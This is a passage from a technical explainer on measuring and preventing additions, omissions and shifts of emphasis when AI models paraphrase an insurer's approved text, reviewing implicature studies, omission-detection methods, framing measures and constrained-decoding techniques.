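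The check depends on a model that can predict what people will infer from a text. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 271 implicatures that linguists had reviewed. People rated how likely each implied belief was, and models answered whether it was true. The table shows how often people's ratings and models' answers agreed with the implicature.

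| Source of the implicature | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" in real conversations | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causal links in news articles | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Invented two-line exchanges | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Other remarks in real conversations | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The perfect score for "some" doesn't establish that the models inferred "not all" from the sentence they were shown. Two models also scored 1.00 when they saw only the implied belief, without the sentence meant to imply it, so they may simply find "not all" statements plausible. On the remarks from real conversations, every model in the main comparison except Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chance.

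Models also had trouble with cancelled implicatures. In the real conversations, the best model recognized an implicature and then weakened it after a cancelling remark in 40 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for people. If an insurer corrected B by adding "you have 30 days in all", a model might still report a 10-day deadline.

Morosi and colleagues tested 25 models on their "if" sentences in late 2025. About half, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept closely to the logical meaning and seldom drew the inferences people draw. Another group read almost every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave the expected answer in 97 percent of the lawn-type items but only 17 percent of the pizza-type ones. Most models applied one rule throughout instead of adjusting their reading to the sentence, as people did. Reasoning models did no better than others.

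More reasoning can even make a model's reading less like a customer's. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with different amounts of thinking. A typical question was whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking reduced such inferences from "some", "or" or both. In GPT-5, high effort rather than minimal effort reduced them by 21 percentage points for "some" and 19 for "or".

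Kou and colleagues also cut off the models' reasoning at various points and forced an answer. Qwen3-8B drew the "not all" inference in 36 percent of cases with no reasoning, 52 percent after 128 tokens and 1 percent after its full reasoning. Its reasoning apparently moved toward the everyday reading and then away from it. Reasoning helped with other inferences, raising the same model's accuracy on presuppositions by 22 points. Unlike Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-V4 drew more inferences from "some" when it reasoned.

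The setting that makes a model a good entailment checker may therefore make it a poor stand-in for a customer. This study used prompts about what a speaker believes. Telling the model to predict how a particular kind of customer would read the text might work better, but an insurer would have to test that against real customers' readings.

### Is it an addition to state what the source only suggests?

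Paraphrase D has the opposite problem to B. It changes "if" to "only if", which the source doesn't assert, though most readers probably already interpret the source that way.

One answer is that D adds nothing. If customers already believe they need a certificate, they learn nothing new from D. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this view in *Entailed Between the Lines*, arguing that NLI models should treat what a text implies as entailed because so much communication works by implication. Models trained on three of the four standard collections they tested recognized only 50 to 53 percent of implied entailments, compared with over 90 percent of explicit ones. A model trained on their new examples recognized 88.5 percent of the implied ones. Under their proposed standard, a checker could reasonably accept D.

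The other answer is that D makes a new commitment. The insurer can add "We may also accept a hospital report" after its approved sentence without contradicting itself, but not after D. A customer who has a hospital report but no certificate might still ask the insurer about it after reading the approved sentence, but would have no reason to ask after reading D. Havaldar and colleagues also leave room for this answer, because they label explicit and implied entailment separately and say that uses such as evaluating summaries need the distinction.

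The specification requires both conditions, so D and B both fail. D asserts something that the source does not, even though it may convey nothing new to most readers. B fails because it conveys something new to them, although it asserts nothing new. A checker trained to accept implied entailments would be a poor test of asserted content, though it could help predict what readers infer. If the insurer never pays without a certificate, it can approve adding "only" to the source. If it sometimes pays without one, the approved sentence already misleads many of its readers, and a faithful paraphrase will mislead them too.

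### Why the specification must name a reader

In Grice's account, hearers work out an implicature from the words, the context and their background knowledge. So the same text conveys different things to different people. A claims handler who knows the 30-day rule would take B for a typing error, while a customer who has seen only B would take it for the deadline.

Even similar readers disagree, so the insurer needs a threshold as well as a description of the readers. It could count a text as conveying a claim if at least a share τ of those readers would infer it in the setting where they see the text. Suppose 88 percent of policyholders read the source's "if" as "only if", as in the lawn items, and all of them read D that way. If τ is 75 percent, both texts convey the restriction, so D adds nothing to conveyed content. If τ is 90 percent, only D conveys it, so D fails this condition too.

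Current models are a doubtful source for such percentages. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared ratings of sentences containing "even" and "only". People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only", while the model's averaged 1.41 and 5.00. The model's ratings were in the same order as people's but exaggerated the difference.

Asking people is more reliable. The insurer could show the source to one group of policyholders and B to another, then ask both whether a certificate sent on day 20 would be in time. If most of the first group said yes and most of the second said no, B would have conveyed a new deadline. A model can suggest questions to ask. A later section covers how courts and regulators describe the reader and judge a text's overall impression.

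## How can omissions and changes of emphasis be measured?

A company can lower its rate of additions just by having its model say less, because shorter replies leave less room for additions. Reversed entailment checks and questions drawn from the source can show that a reply left something out. To compare replies or models, a company also has to measure how much each one left out and decide which omissions matter. Changes of emphasis are harder to measure, because a reply can include every fact and still give the wrong impression.

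### Precision and recall of claims

Researchers separate the two kinds of error with two fractions:

precision = claims in the reply that the source supports / all claims in the reply

recall = required facts that the reply states correctly / all required facts

Suppose the insurer's page on cancelled trips contains four facts: customers claim on the website, the insurer deducts 50 euros from each payment, it pays by bank transfer, and it doesn't cover trips cancelled for work. One model replies only, "You can claim on our website." Another states all four facts and adds, "We settle most claims within a week."

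| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Four facts and one addition | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.89 |

The last column, F1, is the harmonic mean of the other two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The first reply does better on a test for additions and the second has the higher F1, but the insurer shouldn't send either. Good coverage can make up for an addition in F1. That may be acceptable when ranking models, but approving a single reply requires separate minimums for precision and recall.

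### When coverage changes the ranking

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the facts that matter, which most benchmarks don't have. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 timing data, which is detailed enough for a program to list the facts behind a decision such as when to change tyres: the lap of each stop, the tyres used and the time gained. The benchmark has 7,253 instances from 157 races. In each, a model must explain a decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese, using only the data supplied.

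Santillana compared six leading models on a sample of 207 instances. These are the Portuguese results:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

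A company that chose its supplier by precision would have picked Grok, which left out more than half of the facts and had the lowest F1 score. Grok made 4.3 claims per answer on average. Claude, the least precise model, made 11.7 and had the highest F1 score.

The reversal was much weaker in the other two languages. Grok had the best F1 of the six models in English, and in Spanish it ranked first by precision and second by F1. The order changed in every language, but the top model dropped to the bottom only in Portuguese. Santillana also found a milder version of the effect in weather forecasts, where each record has only a few facts to leave out. By the same reasoning, the problem should be small for the insurer's single sentence and larger for a full page of conditions.

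When Santillana told five of the models, in English, to state every fact that the data supported, their mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. This result is surprising and needs replication. Santillana reports that failed calls to the scoring model at one point counted as zero coverage and reversed a ranking, until a rerun corrected it. Still, an insurer shouldn't assume that writing "include everything" in the prompt will be enough to prevent omissions.

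A list of facts is also a poor tool for finding additions. Santillana's checker extracts only the types of claim on its list, such as pit laps and finishing positions. One model named a driver and described a title fight, neither of which was in its data, and still got a perfect precision score.

### Why judge models overlook what is missing

The obvious way to find an omission is to give a judge model both texts and ask whether anything is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations. They removed, added or altered one fact in a note, then had judges score the flawed and intact notes against the transcript. They tried eight designs, varying what the judge checked, how it answered and how often they asked it.

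When the error was an added or altered fact, the flawed note got the lower score in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, the flawed note got the lower score in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent. The judge that Fox's company uses in production scored 52 percent on omissions. Fox and colleagues argue that an added claim gives the judge text to check, while an omission does not.

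The judge caught more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. With a single prompt that told it to work this way, it flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2 percent of the sound ones, compared with 8.3 and 6.5 percent for the best of the eight original designs. Part of the gain may have come from letting the model reason before answering, which the new prompt did and the original designs did not.

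Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. It had to work out the list of facts from a long conversation, and an omission was especially hard to detect when the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note. An insurer's task is easier because its staff can supply the list, and a missing fact is easier to notice in a three-sentence reply.

### COVERAGE-TRACE: altering the source

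In COVERAGE-TRACE, Karkehabadi and colleagues avoid asking a model what is missing. They alter one fact in the source and measure whether the summary becomes less likely:

1. Choose a fact in the source, such as the 30-day deadline.
2. Replace it with a plausible alternative of the same type, such as 60 days, and leave the rest of the source alone.
3. Give a language model the original source and compute how probable it finds the summary, token by token. Do the same with the altered source. The summary stays fixed.
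4. Subtract the second result from the first. Repeat with up to three alternatives and average the differences.

If X is the source, X′ the altered source and S a summary of T tokens, then

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × sum over t of log p(token t of S | X and the earlier tokens of S)

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

omission score = −(average Δ over the altered sources)

Suppose a paraphrase that gives the deadline has an ℓ of −1.2 with the original source and −1.6 with the altered one. Its Δ is 0.4, so its omission score is −0.4. For a paraphrase without the deadline, ℓ might fall from −1.50 to −1.52, for a score of −0.02. The second paraphrase scores higher, which correctly identifies it as the one with the omission.

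Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a chosen fact and the other left it out or made it vague. For example, one summary said that "nearly three quarters" of primary schools were doing well, and its partner said "a large share". They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary without one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold.

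Across four open models, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825. The best method that only compared the texts, an NLI model that tested whether the summary entailed the fact, reached 0.640. Altering a fact other than the one being tested brought the AUROC down almost to chance, so the method responds to the specific fact. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it. The text-only methods may be weak baselines, though, because those that asked a language model used Qwen2.5-14B, which is far weaker than the judge models of late 2026.

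The last control matters most for paraphrase. Karkehabadi and colleagues also reworded the fact in the source without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of this rewording from the effect of changing the meaning. The AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 on the 76 pairs with a usable rewording. The closest unadjusted figures, from one replacement per fact, are 0.713 to 0.779. Much of the original signal therefore came from the wording. In one case, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source put the two summaries in the right order, but changing it to "straightforward" reversed the order.

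A summary can often repeat the source's words, as the one about primary schools did, which can help the method. A paraphrase is meant to change those words. If it replaces "free of charge" with "you pay nothing", altering "free of charge" in the source may lower the paraphrase's likelihood much less than it would lower a copy's. The method could then flag an omission where there is none, and this risk increases with more thorough rewording.

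The method also failed on one case similar to the insurer's, in which the full summary said "two years" and the other said "several years". For a short approved text, it is simpler and probably more accurate to ask a strong judge model whether the paraphrase states each listed fact. COVERAGE-TRACE might serve as a second check, since its errors should have different causes from the judge's.

### Which omissions matter?

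COVERAGE-TRACE tests a fact that someone has already chosen, and doesn't cover how to choose it. Suppose the insurer's approved text also says, "We are sorry that you had to cancel." One paraphrase drops the apology and another drops "within 30 days". If the list of facts has five entries (possible payment, the trip, the certificate, the deadline and the apology), both paraphrases have a recall of 0.8, even though only the missing deadline could make the customer lose the whole claim.

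The version without the deadline is also a broader offer than the source. "We may pay for a cancelled trip if you send us a doctor's certificate" covers a certificate sent on day 60, so a strict entailment check should reject it. Paraphrase C drops the whole condition but passes, because "we may pay" then means only that the insurer pays in some cases. A test for additions can therefore detect an omission that broadens an offer, but not one that only makes it vaguer.

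Weighting the facts by importance would help when comparing models, but it would still let several minor facts make up for a missing deadline. It is safer to mark certain facts as required and reject any paraphrase that omits any of them.

Models are unreliable at deciding which facts those are unless someone gives them criteria. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same medical details by severity, their agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.66 with a written rubric that distinguished critical, supporting and peripheral facts, but that test used a different pair of models and more details. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate samples. They matched the existing grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

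Another way to find omissions is to predict what a human writer would have included. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record doctors would include in their summary. A judge model then checks whether a new AI-written summary covers the 100 sentences ranked highest. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the reported omissions. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4 percent as clinically meaningful, but both confirmed only 28.4 percent. When a language model rated importance instead, the figures fell to 33.2 and 6.8 percent.

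The learned ranking helped, but the second expert disagreed on half of the confirmed omissions. The true level of agreement is uncertain because each candidate came with a model's explanation of the context, and the clinicians saw no deliberately unimportant items to test how readily they said yes. A ranking learned from past summaries also repeats their omissions. If an insurer's staff never mentioned the right to appeal, a model trained on their replies would rank it as unimportant.

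The people who approve the text are the natural ones to decide which facts are required, since they already read every word and could mark those facts as they read. But they are not neutral, because the insurer saves money when a customer misses a deadline. Complaint records would help correct for this, since they show what customers wish someone had told them.

### Paraphrase E and the word "just"

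Paraphrase E reads, "Good news: we may pay for a cancelled trip. You just need to send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days." It mentions every fact on the list, so its recall is perfect, but it gives quite a different impression from the source.

The source states the offer and its condition in one sentence, but E puts the offer in a separate first sentence and presents it as good news. A customer who reads only that sentence gets the same message as in paraphrase C, in a more cheerful tone. In the second sentence, "need to" makes the certificate a requirement, much as "only if" does in D. "Just" suggests that this is easy and that the insurer will ask for nothing else. Many customers will conclude that a certificate guarantees payment, even though E keeps the word "may".

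E therefore changes more than the tone. A strict entailment check could reject "You just need to" because the source doesn't rule out further requirements. "Good news" is harder to test this way because it expresses an attitude rather than a rule.

### Framing and purchase decisions

The best-known attempt to measure such shifts is by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They had models summarize product reviews and news interviews, and used two measures. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, sets them out:

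- **Framing change.** GPT-4o-mini labels the source and the summary as positive, neutral or negative. The score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's.
- **Primacy.** A program cuts the source into thirds and compares embeddings of each third with the summary. The score is the share of summaries that are closer to the first third than to the middle one by more than 0.05.

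Averaged across the models tested, the label changed in 26.42 percent of cases, and 10.12 percent of summaries favored the beginning.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the reader study, in which 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for those who read the originals. The abstract says people were 32 percent more likely to buy, but 32 is the gap in percentage points, and the relative increase is 62 percent.

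The researchers chose examples with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, that change occurred in only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of review summaries, and the most common shift was from positive to neutral. The study is therefore good evidence that a large change in tone can affect decisions, but it does not measure the effect of a typical summary. It also recorded only what participants said they would buy.

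The rates also have weaknesses. A reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that the method forces one label on each text, though many texts mix praise and criticism. Some changes may therefore reflect GPT-4o-mini's choice between two reasonable labels. The models tested were mostly small and old, but the largest open one, Gemma-3-27B, did no better, changing the label in 26.5 percent of reviews and 41.9 percent of interviews.

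Instructions had little effect. In the earlier version, the rate of framing changes was 15.2 percent with a prompt that told Llama-3-8B not to omit any part of a review or alter its sentiment, and 14.5 percent without it.

In the insurer's case, the framing measure might catch "Good news" if the source were labeled neutral and E positive. It would probably miss "just". The primacy measure makes no sense for a one-sentence source.

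### Newer measures of tone

A numerical score can detect smaller shifts than three labels. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared reviews of 905 hotels on TripAdvisor with AI summaries of those reviews. It scored both with VADER, which measures sentiment from −1 to 1 using a list of rated words and some rules. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, and the gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews.

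Some of this gap may come from the measure. VADER adds up the ratings of the words and compresses the total into its range, so a text with many positive words scores close to 1 even if its praise is mild. A fair summary of reviews from eight happy guests and two angry ones could also score well above the average of the ten reviews. The pattern across hotels is harder to explain this way, but it also depends on a single word-based tool.

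Other researchers report drift in the opposite direction. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) describes models trained on human feedback whose summaries became more accurate but lost intensifiers and evaluative adjectives, so that "deeply concerning" might become a plain statement of fact. It measures the drift as a fall in the intensity of such words and in the spread of sentiment scores. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) also defines drift as a move toward a neutral tone. In customer text, this flattening would do the most harm to warnings. A company should therefore check for drift in both directions, and do so in individual replies, because overly cheerful offers and muted warnings could cancel out in an average.

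Sentiment is only one part of emphasis. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) also counts numbered lists and bullet points that were not in the source, and uses a judge model to rate how strongly a text advises the reader, from 1 for balanced description to 5 for explicit instruction. The count would catch a paraphrase that turned the insurer's conditions into a checklist, which customers may assume is complete. The rating might detect "You just need to", but a rule that flags added words such as "just", "simply", "easily" and "good news" would also detect it, with much less computation. The rule would raise some false alarms and miss any phrasing not on its list.

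None of these measures shows what a customer comes to believe. The insurer could test this for E with the two-group test suggested for paraphrase B, asking policyholders how likely it is to pay and whether it might require anything besides the certificate. It should draw the paraphrases at random from the model's output instead of picking extreme ones, and decide beforehand how large a difference between the groups it will accept. A friendlier version that leaves the answers unchanged would be a success, since the insurer wanted plainer and warmer wording.

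## What can constrained generation guarantee?

The checks described so far examine a paraphrase after a model has written it, and all of them miss some additions. In constrained decoding, software works while the model is writing and blocks every token that would break a stated rule, so the output cannot break that rule. It is difficult to find a rule that software can enforce this way and that also excludes additions.

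### Blocking one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, set out the general procedure for controlling them:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. For each candidate, a *monitor* tests whether the text so far plus that token could still grow into a text that satisfies the rule.
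3. The software discards the candidates that fail and picks from the rest.
4. When the model ends the text, the software tests the finished text against the rule and returns it only if it passes.

In their example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and has written "1+2" so far. The monitor blocks a plus sign, because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It allows another 2, because the model can still complete the sum as "1+221". Similarly, if an insurer's rule requires the words "within 30 days" and the model has written "within 3", the monitor allows "0" and blocks "1".

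Let Φ(w) mean that the finished text w satisfies the rule. Then

completable(w) = there is some continuation v for which Φ(wv) holds

Nagy and colleagues call a monitor *sound* if every beginning it accepts is completable, and *complete* if it accepts every completable beginning. They also call constrained decoding itself sound if every text it returns satisfies Φ, and complete if it has a nonzero chance of returning each text that satisfies Φ.

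An incomplete monitor blocks good wordings. An unsound one lets the model continue beginnings that cannot be completed acceptably, which wastes time but releases no bad text, because step 4 still rejects it. Nagy and colleagues show that the procedure is sound even with an unsound monitor, as long as the software check on finished texts is sound, meaning that only texts that satisfy the rule pass. This matters because no program can decide in every case whether a beginning is completable, even for computer code, so users of their system, ChopChop, write approximations.

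### Why the guarantee stops short of "adds nothing"

Suppose the insurer makes "adds nothing to the approved source" the rule. The argument against expecting a guarantee runs as follows:

1. The software returns a text only if the text passes the final check.
2. What it guarantees, then, is that every returned text passes that check.
3. This rules out additions only if no text with an addition can pass.
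4. Every known check of free text passes some texts that contain additions.
5. So constrained decoding can't guarantee that free text adds nothing.

Any guarantee depends on the fourth step. Hobbs and Hinson's checker, one of the most accurate on the main public benchmark, accepted nearly one in four unsupported claims. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a low error rate supports a statistical claim, not a guarantee. Even a perfect entailment check would accept paraphrase B. Translating both texts into logic would allow an exact check of the formulas, but the translation can be wrong, as the next section explains.

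Simple rules about words don't solve the problem either. A rule against "will" would block paraphrase A, but it would also block "It is not certain that we will pay", which has the right meaning. And it would allow "We pay for a cancelled trip if you send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days", which makes the same promise as A.

The alternative is to shrink the set of permitted texts until software can check membership exactly. One of ChopChop's two applications does this for code. Given a reference program and a list of rewriting rules, it lets a model write only programs that those rules can turn into the reference. This is close to "restate but never add", and Nagy and colleagues have a sound and complete monitor for it. An insurer could approve "medical certificate" as a substitute for "doctor's certificate" and permit only texts that such substitutions produce. The guarantee would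 be exact, provided that every substitution preserves the meaning wherever the rules allow it, but it would cover only the wordings that the rules can produce.

The options below run from the strictest to the loosest.

| Option | Certain to block | Makes less likely | Does not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software inserts the whole approved sentence | A, B, C, D, E | | |
| Software fills slots in an approved template | A, B, C, D, E | | |
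| The model copies the sentence | | A, B, C, D, E | |
| Software locks the deadline to an approved list | B | | A, C, D, E |
| Entailment scores steer the model | | A, D, E | B, C |

### Inserting the approved text

In the strictest arrangement, a model chooses which approved text answers the customer, and ordinary software pastes that text into the reply, so the model can't change any of the words.

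However, the software must paste the whole text. Paraphrase C, "We may pay for a cancelled trip", is the first seven words of the approved sentence, so a system that is allowed to select any run of words from the source can produce C without changing a word.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often verbatim extracts mislead. They collected 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles from 16 systems that only copy sentences or clauses from the original. Human annotators found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3 percent of the summaries.

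| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "he" points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word points to nothing, or to several possible things | 15.4% |
| A linking word or clause connects to the wrong neighbor | 1.1% |
| A linking word or clause has lost the text it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave their trash behind, and that an Indian army team therefore planned to clean it up. One summary dropped the sentences about trash, so "That's why" came right after the failed climbs and made them seem to be the reason for the team's trip. Another summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", as if they had died cleaning up rather than trying to climb the mountain.

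By Zhang and colleagues' definitions, only the first and third problems make a summary say something the article does not entail, and those affected at most 5 percent of summaries. The others confuse or mislead the reader. The systems are old, and news articles depend more on context than well-drafted conditions do. But the same problems can occur with an insurer's page that reads, "We cover trips cancelled because of illness. In this case, send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days." If the software pastes the second sentence after one about lost luggage, "in this case" refers to the luggage.

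The simplest system in the study, which took the first three sentences of each article, caused the fewest problems. This suggests approving self-contained passages and having the software always use them whole. The company also has to approve which questions each passage may answer, since the insurer's sentence can sound like a yes after "Am I covered?"

### Templates and fixed answers in use

A template adds some flexibility. The insurer might approve "We may pay for a cancelled trip if you send us {document} within {number} days" and have software fill the slots from its policy records. The words "may" and "if" are fixed, so A, C, D and E can't occur. B can occur only if the record is wrong or a model fills the slot.

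Approving the values for each slot separately is risky. If the insurer accepts a doctor's certificate within 30 days and a hospital report within 14, separate lists would also permit a reply that gives 30 days for the hospital report. Staff need to approve the combinations, and the number of these grows quickly. For example, four openings, three main sentences and three closings make 36 replies.

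Parlant's *Canned Responses* describes a commercial version of this approach. A model first drafts an unconstrained reply, which the customer doesn't see. The system then retrieves approved templates that resemble the draft and fills in their fields, and the model selects the best match. In one example, the draft says the item is in stock and offers help finding it, and the customer receives the approved reply "Yep, we have it. Should I add it to your cart?"

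In "strict" mode, the system can send only the responses provided. If none fits, it sends a no-match message, which the company can also write. The system can use a template that refers to a field, such as a transaction number, only if a tool has supplied that field, so it can't confirm a payment when no payment data exist. A company can run most of a conversation in a looser mode and switch to strict for sensitive topics. When several settings apply, the system uses the strictest one.

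Parlant describes this as completely eliminating the risk of hallucinated output. That is a fair description of the wording if staff have written every word, but the model still chooses the response, and an approved answer to the wrong question can mislead badly. The system also has several openings through which a model's words can return:

- A field whose name begins with "generative" tells the model to invent the value. A template with a generative deadline could produce B.
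- "Composited" mode, according to Parlant's *Message Generation*, joins approved fragments with generated text. The approved sentence could then arrive with "Good news" in front of it, as in E.
- The agent often sends a short preamble while it prepares the answer, and normally writes this itself. A company can supply a fixed set instead, and one of Parlant's examples is "Sure thing." Before the insurer's sentence, even that approved phrase could sound like a promise to pay.

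Rasa's rephraser, by contrast, has a model rewrite the approved template under a prompt, and the documented process includes no monitor or final check. It is therefore not guaranteed to block any of the five paraphrases. According to the documentation, the model sometimes alters the meaning slightly. The main remedy given is to lower the "temperature", the setting that controls how much the wording varies. A lower temperature makes the model stick to its most probable wording, so if "will" is the most probable word, paraphrase A becomes more likely.

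The prompt also includes the customer's message, so a customer can try to override the instructions. But the company can choose which responses the model rewrites. By default, the rephraser rewrites the toolkit's built-in responses, but it rewrites a company's own response only if someone has marked it for rephrasing. An insurer could let it reword greetings but not coverage terms.

### When the model does the copying

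Software can't paste the text if nobody has marked where the relevant passage begins and ends. A company might then tell the model to quote the source exactly. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on copying text from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random strings that resemble security keys, and found that the models often failed.

The model typically made one of two errors. It replaced a correct token in the middle of a passage with a plausible wrong one, as in paraphrases A and B, or it continued past the end of the passage into the next part of the source. It could also stop too soon, as in C. In one case it had to quote a whole laboratory procedure and stopped after the first sentence.

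Their remedy, CopyGen, adds a small trained component that makes three decisions:

1. **When to copy.** It measures how much of the latest output matches a run of text in the source. If the match is long enough, a trained classifier decides whether to start copying.
2. **How far to copy.** It predicts a length and proposes that many tokens from the source.
3. **When to stop.** For each proposed token, it computes a margin, which is the model's score for that token minus its score for the best alternative. Most correct tokens have a large positive margin, and errors cluster near zero. A learned correction raises or lowers each margin, and CopyGen outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin is not positive.

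CopyGen raised the share of exactly correct outputs from 51.9 to 70.3 percent, averaged over three small models and four kinds of text. It also made generation about 15 times faster, because it can output a long passage in one step. But the model still writes freely outside copy mode, and nearly 30 percent of outputs contained an error, so CopyGen does not guarantee a correct output.

Contracts were the hardest, with scores rising only from 13.7 to 23.6 percent. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 56 percent without CopyGen. These scores overstate the difficulty of copying, because the contract task also required finding the right clauses and putting them into a data format. Extra training on such tasks raised the small models' contract scores to between 90 and 99 percent, even without CopyGen.

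An insurer can catch these errors more easily because it has the approved text on file. Software can compare the finished quotation with that text character by character and paste in the original if they differ. Unlike an entailment score, this comparison is exact. As long as the software checks the whole passage, the final quotation is as certain to match the approved text as if it had been inserted directly, even when the copying is unreliable.

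### Locking numbers and names

A looser option lets the model write its own sentences but restricts certain details to an approved list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how well this can work for the names of software packages. Models that help programmers sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code. The real names form a finite list, and *PackMonitor* used the 706,618 names in the main Python package index.

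The monitor switches on when the model writes an installation command. It allows a token only if the letters so far begin a name on the list, and lets the name end only where a listed name ends. In tests of five models without the monitor, between 3 and 8 percent of recommended packages were invented or belonged to another programming language. With the monitor, the rate was zero for all five, and generation took 7 to 28 percent longer. Retraining had reduced the problem in two of the models, but it left some invented names and made both models worse at writing code.

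The guarantee holds because software can check exactly whether a package name is on the list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the list being correct, and that a package can exist and still be wrong for the job. It also covers only names in installation commands, so a model could still mention an invented package elsewhere in its reply.

The insurer could lock the deadline to 30 days. That would block B and allow the other four paraphrases, since A, D and E contain the right number and C contains none. But the insurer would have to solve two problems that don't arise with package names.

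The monitor first has to find the deadline. An installation command always has the same form, but a deadline can be worded as "within 10 days", "in the next week and a half" or "before the tenth day". A monitor that looks for digits misses the last two. The list of permitted numbers also has to include what each number is for. If the approved page mentions 10 days for sending the payment, a single list of numbers will include 10, and B will pass.

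Locking can also replace one addition with another. Suppose the model has begun an unsupported sentence, "We settle most claims within", and is about to write "7 days". A lock that permits only the number 30 forces it to write "30 days" instead. The number 30 is on the approved list, but the source contains nothing about how fast the insurer settles claims.

Locking is therefore useful alongside a checker but does not replace it. Locking protects the exact values, where one wrong digit can make a customer lose the claim, and the checker covers the rest of the sentence.

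### Steering with entailment scores

The loosest option lets the model write freely but lowers the probability of tokens that seem to lead away from the source. For *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a small NLI model to score unfinished sentences. They count a beginning as entailed if some sensible continuation would give a text that the source entails. Like ChopChop, this method checks whether the text so far can be completed acceptably, but here the rule is entailment, and a trained model estimates whether it can be met.

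If p is the estimated probability that the text remains entailed after a candidate token, the method changes the token's score only when p is below 0.5:

new score = old score + λ × log( p / (1 − p) )

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model assigns "may" a probability of 60 percent and "will" 40 percent after "We". If "We will" has a p of 0.2 and λ is 1, the penalty multiplies the weight of "will" by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, and its probability falls to about 14 percent. Paraphrase A is therefore less likely but still possible.

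Even this example makes the method look more effective than it is. After "We will", the model could still write "pay for a cancelled trip if you send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days and we approve your claim", which arguably adds nothing to the source. A perfect scorer would therefore not penalize "will" at that point. The sentence adds something only when it ends without the last condition, and by then the model has already chosen "will". A system that keeps several drafts in parallel can still switch to one with "may", if it has kept one. A wrong name is easier to handle because it is wrong as soon as it appears. In Harary and colleagues' example, the source names a goalkeeper Nicky and the model is about to write "Jeremy".

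The scorer was also weakest early in a sentence. In the first third, its F1 score for detecting unfaithful beginnings was only 27 out of 100, though this was still higher than the 5 scored by an NLI model trained only on complete texts.

The method still raised the share of sentences that a separate checker accepted from 81.5 to 87.0 percent on summaries of BBC articles by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Generation took 1.4 times as long, and a measure of fluency did not change. But the checker rejected the other 13 percent of sentences, and Harary and colleagues warn that their scorer can pass unfaithful text, which may lead users to trust the output too much. The method also needs the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

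Like any entailment check, steering does nothing about B or C, but it should discourage D's "only" and perhaps E's "You just need to".

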